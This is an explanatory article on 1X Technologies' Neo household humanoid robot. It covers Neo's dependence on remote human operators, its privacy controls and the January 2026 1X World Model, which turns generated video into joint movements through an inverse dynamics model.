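# The 1X World Model and Neo's reliance on remote human operators

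## Neo's launch and the two jobs of its remote operators

1X Technologies, a Norwegian-American robotics company, makes Neo, a humanoid robot for household chores. The company opened preorders in October 2025 and promised the first deliveries for 2026. It told buyers that Neo's software could not yet do every chore, and that a 1X employee could operate the robot remotely for the rest. Roboticists call this teleoperation. The operator looks through the robot's cameras and moves its body, usually with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers.

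In January 2026 1X announced new control software, the 1X World Model, which generates a video of a requested task and converts the video into movement. In the company's press release, which the news agency AAP carried as *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, chief executive Bernt Børnich said that Neo could now turn any prompt into new actions "even without prior examples". If so, 1X should need fewer remote operators. How many fewer depends on their jobs, and at launch 1X had given them two.

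### The offer of October 2025

1X began in Norway in 2014, and its backers include OpenAI, EQT Ventures and Samsung, according to Sifted's *OpenAI-backed startup aims to deliver in-home humanoid robots in 2026* (2025). It is now based in Palo Alto, California.

Neo has roughly the height and shape of an adult (5 feet 6 inches) but weighs just 66 pounds, and a soft polymer lattice covers it from head to toe. Each hand has 22 degrees of freedom, meaning 22 independent ways for its joints to move. (For the updated hands of July 2026, 爱范儿's *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了* (2026) gave the figure as 25, which includes three in the wrist.) 1X would later argue that Neo's human-like build lets it make use of videos of people. Two fisheye cameras serve as eyes, supplying the images on which Neo's software acts and letting the remote operator see inside the house.

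Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, announced Neo's prices and delivery dates on 28 October. Buyers could pay $20,000 for Early Access, with priority delivery in 2026, or subscribe for $499 a month and receive the robot at a later date. Deliveries would go mainly to the United States in 2026 and to other markets from 2027. The subscription had a six-month minimum, according to Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025).

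Either way, the customer first paid a $200 deposit, which 1X's *NEO* order page described as fully refundable. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the deposit bought a place on a waitlist for an invitation to purchase, with no commitment about when the invitation would come. The right to a refund lapsed fourteen days after the invitation came. 1X could change the price before accepting an order, and it described the specifications on its site as a general illustration, with no warranty that any product would match them. Customers who paid the deposit in October 2025 had therefore not bought a defined level of autonomy. The deposit and both prices were unchanged in July 2026, when Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected operators to control the robot at first.

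### What Neo was supposed to do alone

Jang and colleagues firmly promised only modest tasks: from the first day, Neo would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. They also advertised a Chores feature, which lets an owner give Neo a list of tasks and a time to do them. Their examples for this feature were more ambitious: folding laundry, organizing shelves and tidying. They did not say which of these Neo would manage without help.

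1X wrote on its *NEO* product page that Neo "works autonomously by default", and gave "Get the door" as the sample command for autonomy. The sample command for Scheduled Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee guides the robot, is "Laundry". 1X thus advertised laundry as one of Neo's chores and also used it as its example of a chore that needs a person.

Journalists differed slightly on which tasks needed a remote operator. Fortune (2026) listed unloading the dishwasher and watering plants as simple tasks, and cleaning the bathroom and vacuuming as complicated ones that require an employee in a headset. It also reported that a person had controlled Neo throughout the *Wall Street Journal*'s trial. Børnich was more optimistic. In an interview reported in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, he said that Neo would do "most of the things in your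 home autonomously" when it shipped, with quality that would vary at first and improve quickly as data came in. This forecast depended on data that customers had not yet provided.

### An Expert Mode session, step by step

According to 1X's product page, owners keep a list of chores in the company's phone app and schedule a session with a 1X Expert for a chore that Neo does not know. Road to VR adds that owners can configure a list of harder tasks for the operators. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, owners can also use the app to set time windows during which an operator may take control.

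The owner's approval is the next step, but the accounts give little detail about it. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) says 1X's technicians can take over "with your permission", and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* likewise says teleoperation happens only on request. This is consistent with 1X's pages, which say the owner does the scheduling. It is unclear whether the booking itself counts as permission or the owner must confirm again when the operator connects. The difference would matter to an owner who is out at the time, as 1X's announcement suggests owners might be when it describes them coming back to a cleaner space. 1X's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*, is more cautious, saying "Users should remain attentive during operation".

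The employee then puts on the headset, a Quest 3 according to Road to VR, sees the room through Neo's cameras, and moves the robot with two motion controllers. 1X says on its product page that Experts "remotely supervise" Neo's actions, which suggests that the robot mostly works by itself, but press accounts describe more direct control. Road to VR also points out that such a headset gives the operator almost no sense of touch, so the robot's movements are slow and deliberate. That is a nuisance for the customer, and possibly a bigger problem for 1X if it wants to train software to imitate those movements.

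Two privacy controls are supposed to limit what the operator sees and where the robot goes. The first is blurring, and no two outlets describe it in quite the same way:

- New Atlas' *1X's first robot housekeeper is available to pre-order in the US* has 1X blurring people in the camera feed, apparently as a matter of course.
- Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, describes an ability to blur faces.
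- In Ynetnews' version 1X blurs the faces of anyone who does not wish to appear.
- Road to VR has only that Neo can "potentially" blur humans.

A blurred face and a blurred person are different levels of protection, and so are a default and an option.

The second control is the no-go zone, a part of the home that the owner closes to the robot. Oitzman understood it as a place Neo never enters, while Ynetnews mentions it only in connection with remote control and gives bedrooms and bathrooms as examples. In either version the zone limits only where Neo walks, so its fisheye cameras can still see through an open bedroom door from the hallway.

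Neither control appears in the launch announcement, the pre-order terms or 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which the company last updated the day before the launch. Several outlets reported the controls in their own words, so the omission is no reason to think 1X invented them. But for these details, a buyer in October 2025 was relying more on what the company had told journalists than on the documents that governed the deposit.

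In its FAQ, as quoted by TechRadar, 1X wrote that it uses data from real-world tasks to build Neo's base intelligence and improve its capabilities and safety. The company promised not to build a profile of the owner or sell the data, and said that owners could opt out. AiNews reported that Neo's on-board autonomy keeps working for those who do. Børnich told the *Wall Street Journal* more bluntly that anyone buying in 2026 was accepting a "social contract", because "if we don't have your data, we can't make the product better". New Atlas took this to mean that early buyers in particular have to be open to data capture, which is hard to reconcile with an opt-out. Perhaps 1X meant the opt-out for people willing to accept a less useful robot, since Børnich also spoke of a scale on which owners choose their own position.

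The privacy policy covers contact details, payments, cookies and job applications, but not camera footage from a robot or Expert sessions. The pre-order terms refer to separate Terms of Sale, which customers would see at purchase, so any binding rules about footage would have to come later. Those rules would also have to deal with footage already used for training. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, undoing it is "virtually impossible". Deleting a video does not remove its effect on software that 1X has already trained with it.

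(Owners can also pilot Neo themselves, through the app and a VR device. This is teleoperation too, but no 1X employee takes part and it is not Expert Mode.)

### Redwood, and some terms

1X would use these recordings to train a *policy*, the software that decides a robot's next movements from what it senses and what someone has asked it to do. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements. Engineers usually train a VLA on many *teleoperated demonstrations*, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. According to eWeek's *How 1X Is Teaching Its Humanoid Robot to Learn on Its Own*, a simple chore such as picking up a cup has traditionally required thousands of hours of data from human operators.

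The VLA that 1X announced for Neo at launch is Redwood, which 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) had introduced that June. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model running outside the robot picks out from the conversation what the owner wants, and a second program turns that goal into a list of numbers.
2. Redwood combines those numbers with the camera images and with recent readings of the positions of Neo's joints and the forces on them.
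3. From the combination it produces movements for the arms, hands, pelvis and legs together. The component that does this is a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it into a usable movement.
4. It repeats this about five times a second, on the robot's own chip.

Redwood is small for a model of this kind, with 160 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). 1X trained it on teleoperated and autonomous episodes from Neo and an older wheeled robot, EVE. 1X listed its tasks as retrieving objects, opening doors and moving around the home, which is very close to the list of things Neo would do alone from the first day.

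A *world model*, by contrast, predicts how a scene will change, and 1X's does so by generating video. It can't move the robot on its own. If it generates a video of a plate sliding into a rack, other software must work out which movements would produce that result. When preorders opened, 1X already had a world model, but had presented it as an evaluation tool for predicting the outcome of Neo's actions before the robot took them. 1X began using it to control the robot in January 2026, according to the company's *Artificial Intelligence* overview.

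### Two jobs in one session

1X described Expert Mode as "helping NEO learn while getting the job done". The operators' two jobs are to produce demonstrations that train the policy and to finish chores in customers' homes. A single session can do both, so the two are easy to confuse, and the press has often confused them. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (April 2026) described teleoperation of the first robots only as a way for the AI to learn from real homes, although operators also use it to finish customers' chores.

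If Neo cannot load a dishwasher and a 1X employee does it remotely, the customer gets the chore done and 1X gets camera footage and a record of the operator's movements. 1X can use this data for training unless the customer has opted out. An opt-out that covers Expert sessions would separate the operator's two jobs, because the operator would finish the chore without helping to train the policy.

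Suppose 1X finds a way to teach Neo to load a dishwasher from films of people in their own kitchens, without any operator recordings. Operators would no longer have to demonstrate this chore, but customers might still need their live help, depending on how reliable the resulting policy is. Say that Neo places each item correctly 98% of the time and that a load has 20 items (both numbers are invented for the example). If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a load with no mistakes is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. In about one load in three, Neo would make a mistake such as dropping a glass or blocking the spray arm with a plate, and the owner would have to fix it or call an Expert. To reduce that to one load in fifty, Neo would have to place each item correctly 99.9% of the time.

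The reverse is just as possible. 1X could pay operators to load dishwashers in its own offices for a year, until Redwood reached 99.9%. No customer would then need an operator for that chore, but 1X would still need operators to demonstrate the next one. 1X was already working partly this way, having gathered Redwood's training data on Neos in its offices and in employees' homes before it took any preorders.

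The two jobs also grow differently. The need for demonstrations rises with the number of chores 1X wants to teach, and in principle the same recordings can serve every robot. The need for live help rises with the number of robots in homes and how often each one gets stuck. Live help is also the job that lets a stranger see inside someone's home. One opinion piece in The Robot Report, a trade publication, proposes that 1X keep live help as a service in its own right and sell Neo as a body for remote workers, such as a "remote maid" who cleans homes or hotels from miles away. That business would make sense even if 1X never used the recordings for training.

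Still, the jobs are partly connected. An Expert session records a chore that the policy could not do, in a home that may look nothing like 1X's offices, and 1X probably lacks this kind of recording most. 1X also gets data when Neo attempts the chore alone and fails, but that data has more limited uses. As 1X described Redwood's training, the examples of how to move come from successes, while failed attempts only improve side predictions, such as where Neo's hands and the relevant objects are in the image.

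## What 1X said the update would change, and how commentators judged it

Most of 1X's claims in January 2026 were about training data. The company said Neo would need fewer people to teach it. 1X promised less about live help in customers' homes, and attached more conditions to those promises.

### Claims about training data

In the press release that AAP carried, 1X wrote that humanoid AI had long progressed only as fast as human operators could collect robot data. It said the world model "enables NEO to collect its own data and master new capabilities autonomously". 1X added that the system would improve as video models improve, because it is built around one. Those gains would not require any operator or robot time.

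1X (2026) was more precise in its technical post of the same day, which claimed that the model can cope with unfamiliar objects, movements and chores without being pre-trained on a large body of robot data or given "any related teleoperated demonstrations". The word "related" matters because 1X did fine-tune the model on 70 hours of robot data, nearly all of it showing Neo picking things up or putting them down. 1X claimed to have dropped the separate demonstrations for each new chore, so that nobody had to steer Neo through ironing a shirt before it tried to iron one. That is still a big change from VLAs, which 1X estimates need tens of thousands of hours of robot data to learn tasks that people find simple.

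Børnich said that Neo's intelligence should now grow with the number of deployed robots instead of the number of people gathering data, according to *AI startup says it's relying less on humans to train its robot*, The Gentle Light's summary of Business Insider's report on the update.

When preorders opened, Particle News' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Humanoid Home Robot* reported that early testers had found Neo slow, unsteady and not very autonomous, and that 1X said software updates would fix this with the help of teleoperation data. Less than three months later, 1X had changed its plan and expected the robots to supply the data themselves.

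### Claims about live help

The boldest statements in the press release sound as if they were about live help. Daniel Ho, an AI researcher at 1X, said that "you can turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action", including for tasks and objects that Neo has never seen. But a robot can act autonomously and still fail, so owners might still need Expert Mode to get a chore done. 1X was more careful on its AI overview page, where it promised only an attempt: "Ask NEO anything and watch it attempt the task entirely autonomously."

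TechCrunch objected that "any prompt" claimed too much. A 1X spokesperson told the publication that today's robots would not take in video and a prompt and immediately perform a task that was new to them. This is hard to reconcile with 1X's technical post, which described Neo doing some new tasks without any examples of them. Perhaps the spokesperson meant that 1X could not promise this for every request in a customer's home, which is a weaker claim than the press release's but more believable.

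Børnich also told Business Insider that the model does what the operator would do. This is a reasonable description of the mechanism, since an operator pictures the finished task and then works out the movements, and 1X's software does much the same with a generated video. The comparison applies both to operators recording demonstrations in 1X's offices and to those emptying a customer's dishwasher. It describes which part of the work the software takes over, but not how well the software does it.

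A company spokesperson came closest to a direct claim about operators, saying that the update "significantly reduces" teleoperation. The Gentle Light reports this with the qualifications that people will still sometimes pilot early units remotely and that Neo may perform tasks imperfectly. The summary includes no figure or baseline for the reduction and does not indicate which job would shrink.

The missing baseline matters because teleoperation can fall per robot while the total rises. Imagine 1,000 Neos in homes, each needing an hour of Expert help a week. That is full-time work for 25 people on a 40-hour week. Now let the update halve the need, and let the fleet grow to 10,000, which is roughly the number of robots that 1X expected to build in 2026. The company would have significantly reduced teleoperation per home, and it would employ 125 operators. (The hours are invented; 1X has not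 published its own.)

1X did not mention Expert Mode in either the press release or the technical post. TestingCatalog's *1X unveils 1XWM world model for NEO robot platform* reported that the first release went to a limited group, mainly for research and internal evaluation, and that wider commercial use would follow after more validation. If that is right, the January update first changed 1X's research program, and its effect on live help was a forecast.

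### Whether 1X promised full autonomy in 2026

The Gentle Light reports that 1X "aims for a fully autonomous product in 2026", which is the summary's wording and not a quotation from the company.

1X made no such promise in its own January documents. In the press release, it scheduled priority deliveries for 2026 but did not specify how autonomous Neo would be by then. It called the model "the first major step toward a future" in which robots teach themselves. In the final section of the technical post, "Towards full world model autonomy", 1X wrote that the model still had to improve at the longer and more complex tasks that useful household autonomy requires.

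A later statement fits this reading. Koetsier's *Neo's amazing new hands* reports that Dar Sleeper of 1X, who co-wrote the launch announcement, said in mid-2026 that Neo would ship with more hardware capability than its AI can use, and that software updates would then close the gap in customers' homes. Sleeper was promoting the hardware, but he was also conceding that the software would not be finished on delivery.

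### The flywheel

1X's case for needing fewer operators in the long run rests on what it calls a flywheel, a loop in which each turn makes the next one easier. It goes like this:

1. More Neos in homes means more experience, that is, more recorded attempts at varied tasks.
2. Neo succeeds at least occasionally at tasks that nobody taught it.
3. Somebody or something can tell the successes from the failures.
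4. Training on these attempts improves the model, which then succeeds more often and at more tasks.

If all four hold, the pace of progress depends on the number of robots, and operators no longer limit it.

Børnich made an earlier version of this argument before Neo had a world model to control it. In a June 2025 interview he called homes a better data engine than factories, because household tasks vary constantly, and planned to put 100 Neos into homes by the end of that year. TBPN Digest's *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025) reports his argument that robots must learn from what they planned, what they did and what resulted, and that static internet data would not be enough. Seven months later 1X was praising internet video. The two positions are compatible if internet video only gets the robot started and it learns the rest from experience, but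 in that case most of the learning Børnich originally had in mind was still to come in January 2026.

Delivering more robots will give 1X more experience only if owners let the company use their data and let Neo try things. An owner who wants the laundry folded by six o'clock may well book an Expert, which gives 1X one more teleoperated demonstration but no autonomous attempt. Failed attempts also do less damage in 1X's offices than in a kitchen full of wine glasses. Improving Neo through exploration in homes therefore requires patience from people who paid $20,000 to have chores done.

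1X said, "We don't need perfect performance across the board to make deep progress," and that non-zero success across many tasks would be enough. In principle that's correct, since a robot that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts per success on average. To collect 1,000 successes, it needs about 3,300 attempts if *p* is 30%, and 100,000 if *p* is 1%. A large fleet could make either number of attempts. If *p* is zero, adding robots doesn't help, and 1X listed pouring and drawing among the tasks that remained challenging.

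Long chores make the condition harder to meet. If a chore has ten steps and Neo gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole chore about once in 1,024 attempts. 1X could avoid this by scoring and training each step separately, but it would then need a way to divide the chore into steps and judge each one.

Neo's attempts at a task need to be labelled correctly as successes or failures before the model trains on them. If Neo drops a coat while trying to hang it up and the recording is labelled a success, training on it teaches the model to drop coats. People could do the labelling, which would be easier than teleoperation because it requires no headset or live connection. However, the human labor would still grow with the number of attempts.

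1X has worked on automating this. It said at the time that its 2025 version of the world model, which evaluated policies and did not yet control Neo, learned to predict whether an attempt would succeed or fail. In the accompanying technical report, *1X World Model: Evaluating Bits, not Atoms*, 1X found that the model's evaluations became more accurate with more data from robots acting autonomously. This would help the flywheel, because the same experience would improve both the robot and its evaluator. But the model often did poorly with unfamiliar tasks and surroundings. With too little data on an air fryer, for instance, it treated the tray and the body as a single piece. An automatic evaluator of this kind would be least reliable on new tasks, where a self-teaching robot needs it most.

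The judge's errors matter more when Neo's success rate is low. Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures (again an invented figure). If Neo succeeds in half its attempts, 90% of the recordings marked as successes are real successes. If it succeeds in only 5%, about a third are, because the judge has many more failures to mislabel. So a "non-zero" success rate is too weak a condition unless the judge is very accurate.

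In the January post, 1X also discussed a different kind of selection, made before Neo moves. The system generates several videos of the task, and a person or a vision-language model picks the best one for Neo to execute. This can eliminate bad plans, such as picking up the whole tissue box when someone asked for a tissue. It can't replace a judge of real attempts, because the robot sometimes misses even when the generated video shows it succeeding, as 1X acknowledged.

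In January, eWeek wrote favorably about the idea that Neo learns from its attempts, with successes reinforcing what the robot knows and failures giving the model new data. The idea has some merit for a world model, because a video of a glass slipping out of Neo's hand is a good example of how glasses fall, provided the caption describes a glass falling. 1X says Redwood also trains on both failures and successes.

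1X went further and wrote that "NEO can only improve from here". That does not follow, because mislabelled attempts can make a model worse and even good data can crowd out other good data. 1X suspected a similar effect in its own experiments, where adding first-person video of people helped with new tasks but may have diluted the training for familiar ones.

Børnich has since argued for giving robot data a larger role. In 2026 1X set up a World Model Lab under Sam Sinha, a founding researcher from Luma AI. Koetsier's *1X Launches Humanoid Robot World Model Lab* reports Børnich's argument that developers must feed a model the right data in the right order, and that many go wrong by treating robot data as an afterthought. 1X's January model used robot data last, and only 70 hours of it, compared with 900 hours of first-person human video, so the criticism seems to apply to the company's own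 earlier method. A model that takes in robot data earlier would presumably need much more of it. The fleet will supply that data if the data flywheel works, but otherwise 1X will have to go back to paying operators to produce it.

Even if the flywheel works perfectly, it only removes operators as a limit on training, and customers may still need live help. Operators are also useful inside the loop, because when Neo never succeeds at a task, the quickest way to get the first success is for someone to demonstrate it.

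### How commentators judged the update

The most direct technical criticism came from Machine Heart, a Chinese AI publication, which pointed to cases where the generated video shows success but the real hand misses the object. 1X had disclosed this problem itself, explaining that the video model learns from single-camera footage and so represents depth poorly, which makes Neo reach too far or not far enough. It proposed adding depth or stereo information in future work.

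humanoid.guide's *1x world model* was more hopeful, on a condition. If the model "holds up outside curated demos", its writers thought, robots could learn household skills "at internet speed rather than operator speed". They considered the collection of varied, high-quality demonstrations one of the main constraints on humanoids, and computing power less of one, so a method that avoids it would matter even if it started out clumsy. 1X had gone a little beyond curated demos by running each of its test tasks 30 times and publishing the results, including poor ones. But 1X chose the tasks and ran the trials itself, and nobody had yet tried the model in a stranger's living room.

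NVIDIA's *Pretrained to imagine, fine-tuned to act* makes a similar conditional case for the whole family of methods. It argues that VLAs have to learn from robot data how words and pixels turn into behavior, while video models already capture how a scene changes in response to an instruction. If that knowledge carries over to controlling a robot, as 1X is betting it will, there may be less left to learn.

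*Where autonomy works*, a review of the evidence on robot autonomy by the research institute Epoch AI, found that robots rarely demonstrate transfer, meaning success with new objects, places or tasks without extensive retraining. "Unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed", the review said. It named 1X as the company that derives actions from video generation, and considered broad pretraining of this general kind the most promising way forward. It also noted that, to get the best performance on hard tasks, developers still fine-tune such models on task-specific data, which 1X hoped to do without.

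Epoch AI's one specific comment on Neo was that the robot did not appear to be acting autonomously in the plant-watering demonstration its researchers considered. 1X can answer that its January trials included a task with a watering can and that the world model controlled the robot. Those trials are the kind of evidence that Epoch AI asks for, but each action lasted only about as long as a five-second video. Watering the plants in a home requires finding them, pouring the right amount and keeping water off the furniture. Epoch AI's researchers also suggested that better than 90% reliability at folding laundry and cleaning could be enough for a robot to find a large market at around $20,000, which is Neo's price.

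The most enthusiastic assessment came from Eric Jang, another co-author of Neo's launch announcement, who had worked at 1X since 2022 and announced his departure on 21 January, nine days after the update. His *Leaving 1X* (2026) named the world model as an example of work that shows "a realistic path towards the product working". Jang thinks that progress in applied deep learning comes from finding a few "magical objects" that generalize better than anyone would expect, and he counts video models among them because what they learn is not too different from what a robot needs to learn. He knew the system far better than any journalist did, but he was also praising his own team's work. He did not say how much operator work the model would save.

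When 1X showed off Neo's new hands in July 2026, reviewers were impressed with the hardware but no more convinced of the robot's autonomy than before. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, wrote for Digital Trends that Neo's hardware "still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores". The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) explained that Neo has to spot an object, choose the right grip and do this repeatedly in a messy, unprepared room, which one polished clip cannot show. 1X had claimed in January that the model copes with clutter and changing light. The Next Web suggested that the next video should show Neo doing an ordinary chore from start to finish on its own.

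钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, was harsher. Citing Wired, he reported that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in the hand demonstrations. He described 1X as using soft, human-like hardware, with remote operators as a fallback, to get into homes early, collect data and make the robot smarter later. Apart from the tone, this is close to what Børnich has said about early customers.

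### Paying for a remote helper

Some of the best-known objections to Neo predate the update, so they concern the October 2025 offer, not the world model.

Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and technology, asked on 10 November 2025 why anyone would pay for a robot that a person has to operate: "Why not just hire an actual person at that point?" In *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025), he expected nearly every domestic chore to need teleoperation at first. He doubted that this would save time, because an owner would have to schedule the session, perhaps put away the breakables, and keep the cat from running between the legs of a 66-pound robot on the stairs. He thought few people would make an appointment for someone else to empty the dishwasher.

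The cost of this help was unclear. The roboticist Christian Hubicki told Novella he had heard that Expert Mode would cost $500 a month, with three years included in the price of the robot, but Novella could not confirm this. If it was true, a buyer would pay $20,000 for 36 months of robot and remote labor, or about $556 a month.

1X maintains that Neo works autonomously by default and that Experts handle only the chores it doesn't know. The world model would strengthen that defense if it reduced the number of those chores. Novella also foresaw that this would be difficult, because a home robot has to be extremely reliable and the last few percentage points of reliability are often the hardest to get.

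Hubicki was more positive than Novella about the machine and thought $20,000 was a good price for a humanoid. He also suspected that 1X was selling Neo early to get training data. If anything, the update makes this suspicion more plausible, because 1X needs robots in as many different homes as possible for the flywheel, while under the October plan operators could have produced much of the data in 1X's own offices.

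Several people already saw remote operation as temporary. Road to VR called it "a stopgap measure". In *first humanoid home robot*, a December message to an AI mailing list, Touretzky (2025) described it as an interim strategy until 1X has enough data for real autonomy. But he agreed with technology reviewer Marques Brownlee's criticism of the company's "fake it 'til you make it" approach, and added that this approach often ends in disappointment. Whether that criticism is fair depends mostly on what 1X tells buyers, and the company had told them about Expert Mode from the start.

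### Privacy

The other early objection was that Neo let a stranger see into the home. After the *Wall Street Journal*'s test, Gizmodo's *Neo wants to usher in the era of robotics slop* joked that for $20,000 "you can invite a stranger into your home to sort of do your chores". DroneXL (2025) objected that every task required an operator watching the inside of the home through Neo's cameras. 1X responded by pointing to the owner's controls, namely authorization, blurring and no-go zones.

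The world model did not end this criticism. In July 2026 Mielnik still had doubts about users' privacy because operators would control the robot at first. The Next Web called Expert Mode a clever way to run a fleet, but pointed out that a stranger may be steering a camera-equipped machine around the home. As late as October, the Russian magazine Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) introduced Neo as a robot controlled by an operator in a VR headset.

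These critics all worried about the live operator. Fewer Expert sessions would address that concern, but the flywheel also creates privacy problems. It depends on recordings of Neo's attempts in people's homes, and if people do the scoring, someone at 1X will watch those recordings afterwards. The January version of the model also ran on a server and started from a picture of the scene in front of the robot, so an owner who never booked an Expert would still be sending 1X images of the house.

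## How the world model turns a request into movement

Put a box of tissues on a table in front of Neo and send the robot the prompt "pull tissue". 1X used this task in its January experiments, and it is short enough to follow all the way from the request to the movement:

1. 1X's software sends the prompt to a server, together with the current image from Neo's camera.
2. The video model on the server generates five seconds of video, starting from that image. In a good video, Neo's own hand reaches out, pinches the tissue and pulls it free while the box stays where it is.
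3. A second model, the *inverse dynamics model* or IDM, infers which movements of Neo's joints would lead from one frame of the video to a later one.
4. Neo makes those movements.

The video model outputs only pictures, and the inverse dynamics model (IDM) only produces movements meant to reproduce what they show. If the video shows Neo lifting the whole box, as sometimes happened with this prompt, even a perfect IDM will make Neo lift the whole box.

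Redwood, 1X's vision-language-action model, would handle the same request without generating images of the future. It would process the scene and select an action about 25 times in the same five seconds.

A VLA has to learn this from recordings of a robot's movements. A video model only has to predict the next frames, so it can learn from any clip of a person pulling a tissue out of a box, without data on the angle of the person's elbow. 1X also thinks VLAs start from the wrong kind of pretraining. The vision-language models inside them learn mostly to recognize and describe objects, and much less to predict what happens when someone pulls on an object.

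The video step takes a lot of computing. The video model has 14 billion parameters, nearly 90 times as many as Redwood, and needs several graphics processors on a server, while Redwood needs only the robot's own chip.

### The earlier world models

1X has used the name "world model" since 2024, but the versions it built for evaluation worked in reverse, taking a series of movements as input and predicting the resulting video.

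1X introduced its first world model in September 2024 as a virtual simulator. The company had found it very hard to tell whether a new policy was better than the old one. A robot that can do 1,000 tasks needs 1,000 tests, and the results become outdated as the room and the lighting change. One of its T-shirt-folding models got worse over 50 days because of changes like these. The simulator learned from thousands of hours of EVE data and could show different futures from the same starting images, depending on the proposed movements. It also made mistakes that no physics-based simulator would make, such as leaving a plate hanging in the air.

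The June 2025 version also covered Neo and predicted four seconds at a time. 1X wrote then that a world model for simulating robots must follow exact trajectories "rather than loose directives like 'Grab the mug'". In one comparison, the real Neo had a mug in front of it, but the model had no information about the mug. The model showed the hand closing on empty space, as a simulator should when given those commands. Its predictions of whether an attempt would succeed could be useful without being very accurate. 1X calculated that a model with 70% accuracy could pick the better of two policies 90% of the time if their real success rates differed by 15 percentage points.

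The January 2026 model accepts the kind of loose instruction that 1X had ruled out for a simulator. It generates video from the words, and the inverse dynamics model (IDM) then works out the movements from the video. (Forward dynamics predicts the result of a movement.) The important change for the operators is that a model that produces the movements itself might not need human demonstrations. A simulator saves testing time, but the policy being tested still has to learn from those demonstrations.

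### Training the video model

1X started from a video model already trained on web-scale video. Such models make convincing clips, but 1X lists several reasons why a robot can't simply act them out. The camera may be in the wrong place, the depth may be off, or the arm may bend in a way that Neo's doesn't. Objects may also jump from one place to another, which Neo can't make real objects do.

The second stage of training used 900 hours of egocentric video, filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task. After this stage, the model could depict general object handling but still struggled to show Neo doing it. The third stage used 70 hours of recordings from Neo to teach the model what the robot looks like and how its joints move.

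1X also had a vision-language model rewrite the captions in more detail. Many egocentric datasets describe each clip in only a few words, whereas the original video model had learned from detailed descriptions. For example, "pull tissue" might become a sentence about which hand reaches for the box, where the fingers close and in which direction they pull. The direction is needed to distinguish pulling a tissue from lifting the box.

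To choose among the versions of the model saved during training, 1X ran the IDM on each version's videos and compared the inferred movements with the robot's actual movements. The comparison used dynamic time warping, which lines up two sequences even when one runs faster than the other. A version would score badly if its videos looked good but implied the wrong movements.

### Why a human-like body helps

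The 900 hours of video show human arms and hands, and Neo has to make similar movements with its own. 1X argues that this works because the robot resembles a person in two ways.

First, Neo's body is shaped much like a person's, so if a person in a video pinches a tissue between thumb and finger, Neo can do roughly the same. A robot with a suction cup would need a different plan, and the video model's training data would include few examples of it.

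The second is how the body responds when it touches something. Video shows motion but no forces. A person's hand gives a little when it bumps into a box, and the box usually stays upright. A stiff, heavy arm following the same path might push the box off the table. 1X says "What the model can visualize, NEO usually can do," because Neo's friction, inertia and contact behavior are often close enough to a person's for the video model's predictions to hold.

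That is the company's judgement of its own hardware, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. *EgoWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes the complementary point that first-person video mixes things a robot can use, such as objects, scenes and the meaning of the task, with things it can't, such as the shape of the human body and head movements. A more human-like robot has less to discard, but Neo's hands and joint limits still differ from a person's, and the 70 hours of Neo recordings have to make up the difference.

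### From frames to joint movements

The inverse dynamics model (IDM) takes two frames of the video, eight frames apart, and infers the robot's movements between them. It then moves forward through the video and does the same for the next pair. 1X adapted this method from *DREAMGEN* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which gave its IDM no instruction and no joint readings so that the model would learn only how the robot moves.

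One of the two parts of 1X's inverse dynamics model (IDM) is a backbone from Depth Anything, a network that estimates how far away things are in a single image. 1X uses the backbone's internal description of each frame. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) describes a nearly identical design in more detail. That design discards the part of Depth Anything that produces a depth map, keeps the first 11 of the backbone's 24 layers fixed and retrains the rest. The paper's IDM predicts 20 successive positions for every joint from two frames a second apart.

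The second part, the *flow-matching head*, turns the description into movements. Flow matching is a way to train a network to get from random noise to a correct answer along a straight line. Let *a* be the movement that the robot really made, *ε* a random number and *t* a time between 0 and 1. In training, the network receives a mixture of the two,

*a*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*,

along with *t* and the description of the frames, and it must predict the direction from the noise to the answer, *a* − *ε*. The penalty is the squared error. To use the trained network, one starts from fresh noise at *t* = 0 and follows the predicted direction in small steps until *t* = 1.

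Suppose Neo's elbow turned 10 degrees and the random number was 2. A quarter of the way along, the mixture is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. The correct prediction is +8, because moving by 8 from 2 gives 10. The real head does this for many joints and moments at once. *Vidarc* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to generate video.

Different starting noise gives slightly different answers, so 1X runs the head several times and averages the results. It also averages over the overlapping windows, since each step from one frame to the next falls inside up to eight of them. This makes the motion smoother. Averaging suits this case because the video already determines which side of an object the hand passes, so the answers should be close together. If some answers went to the left of a glass and others to the right, their average would go through the glass.

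1X trained the IDM on 400 hours of unfiltered robot data, including random play and movements with no purpose. Aimless recordings are useless as demonstrations, but they can train an IDM because it only has to match pictures with movements. They may even work better than recordings of purposeful tasks, because a generated video can show Neo's arm in positions it never reaches when picking up cups.

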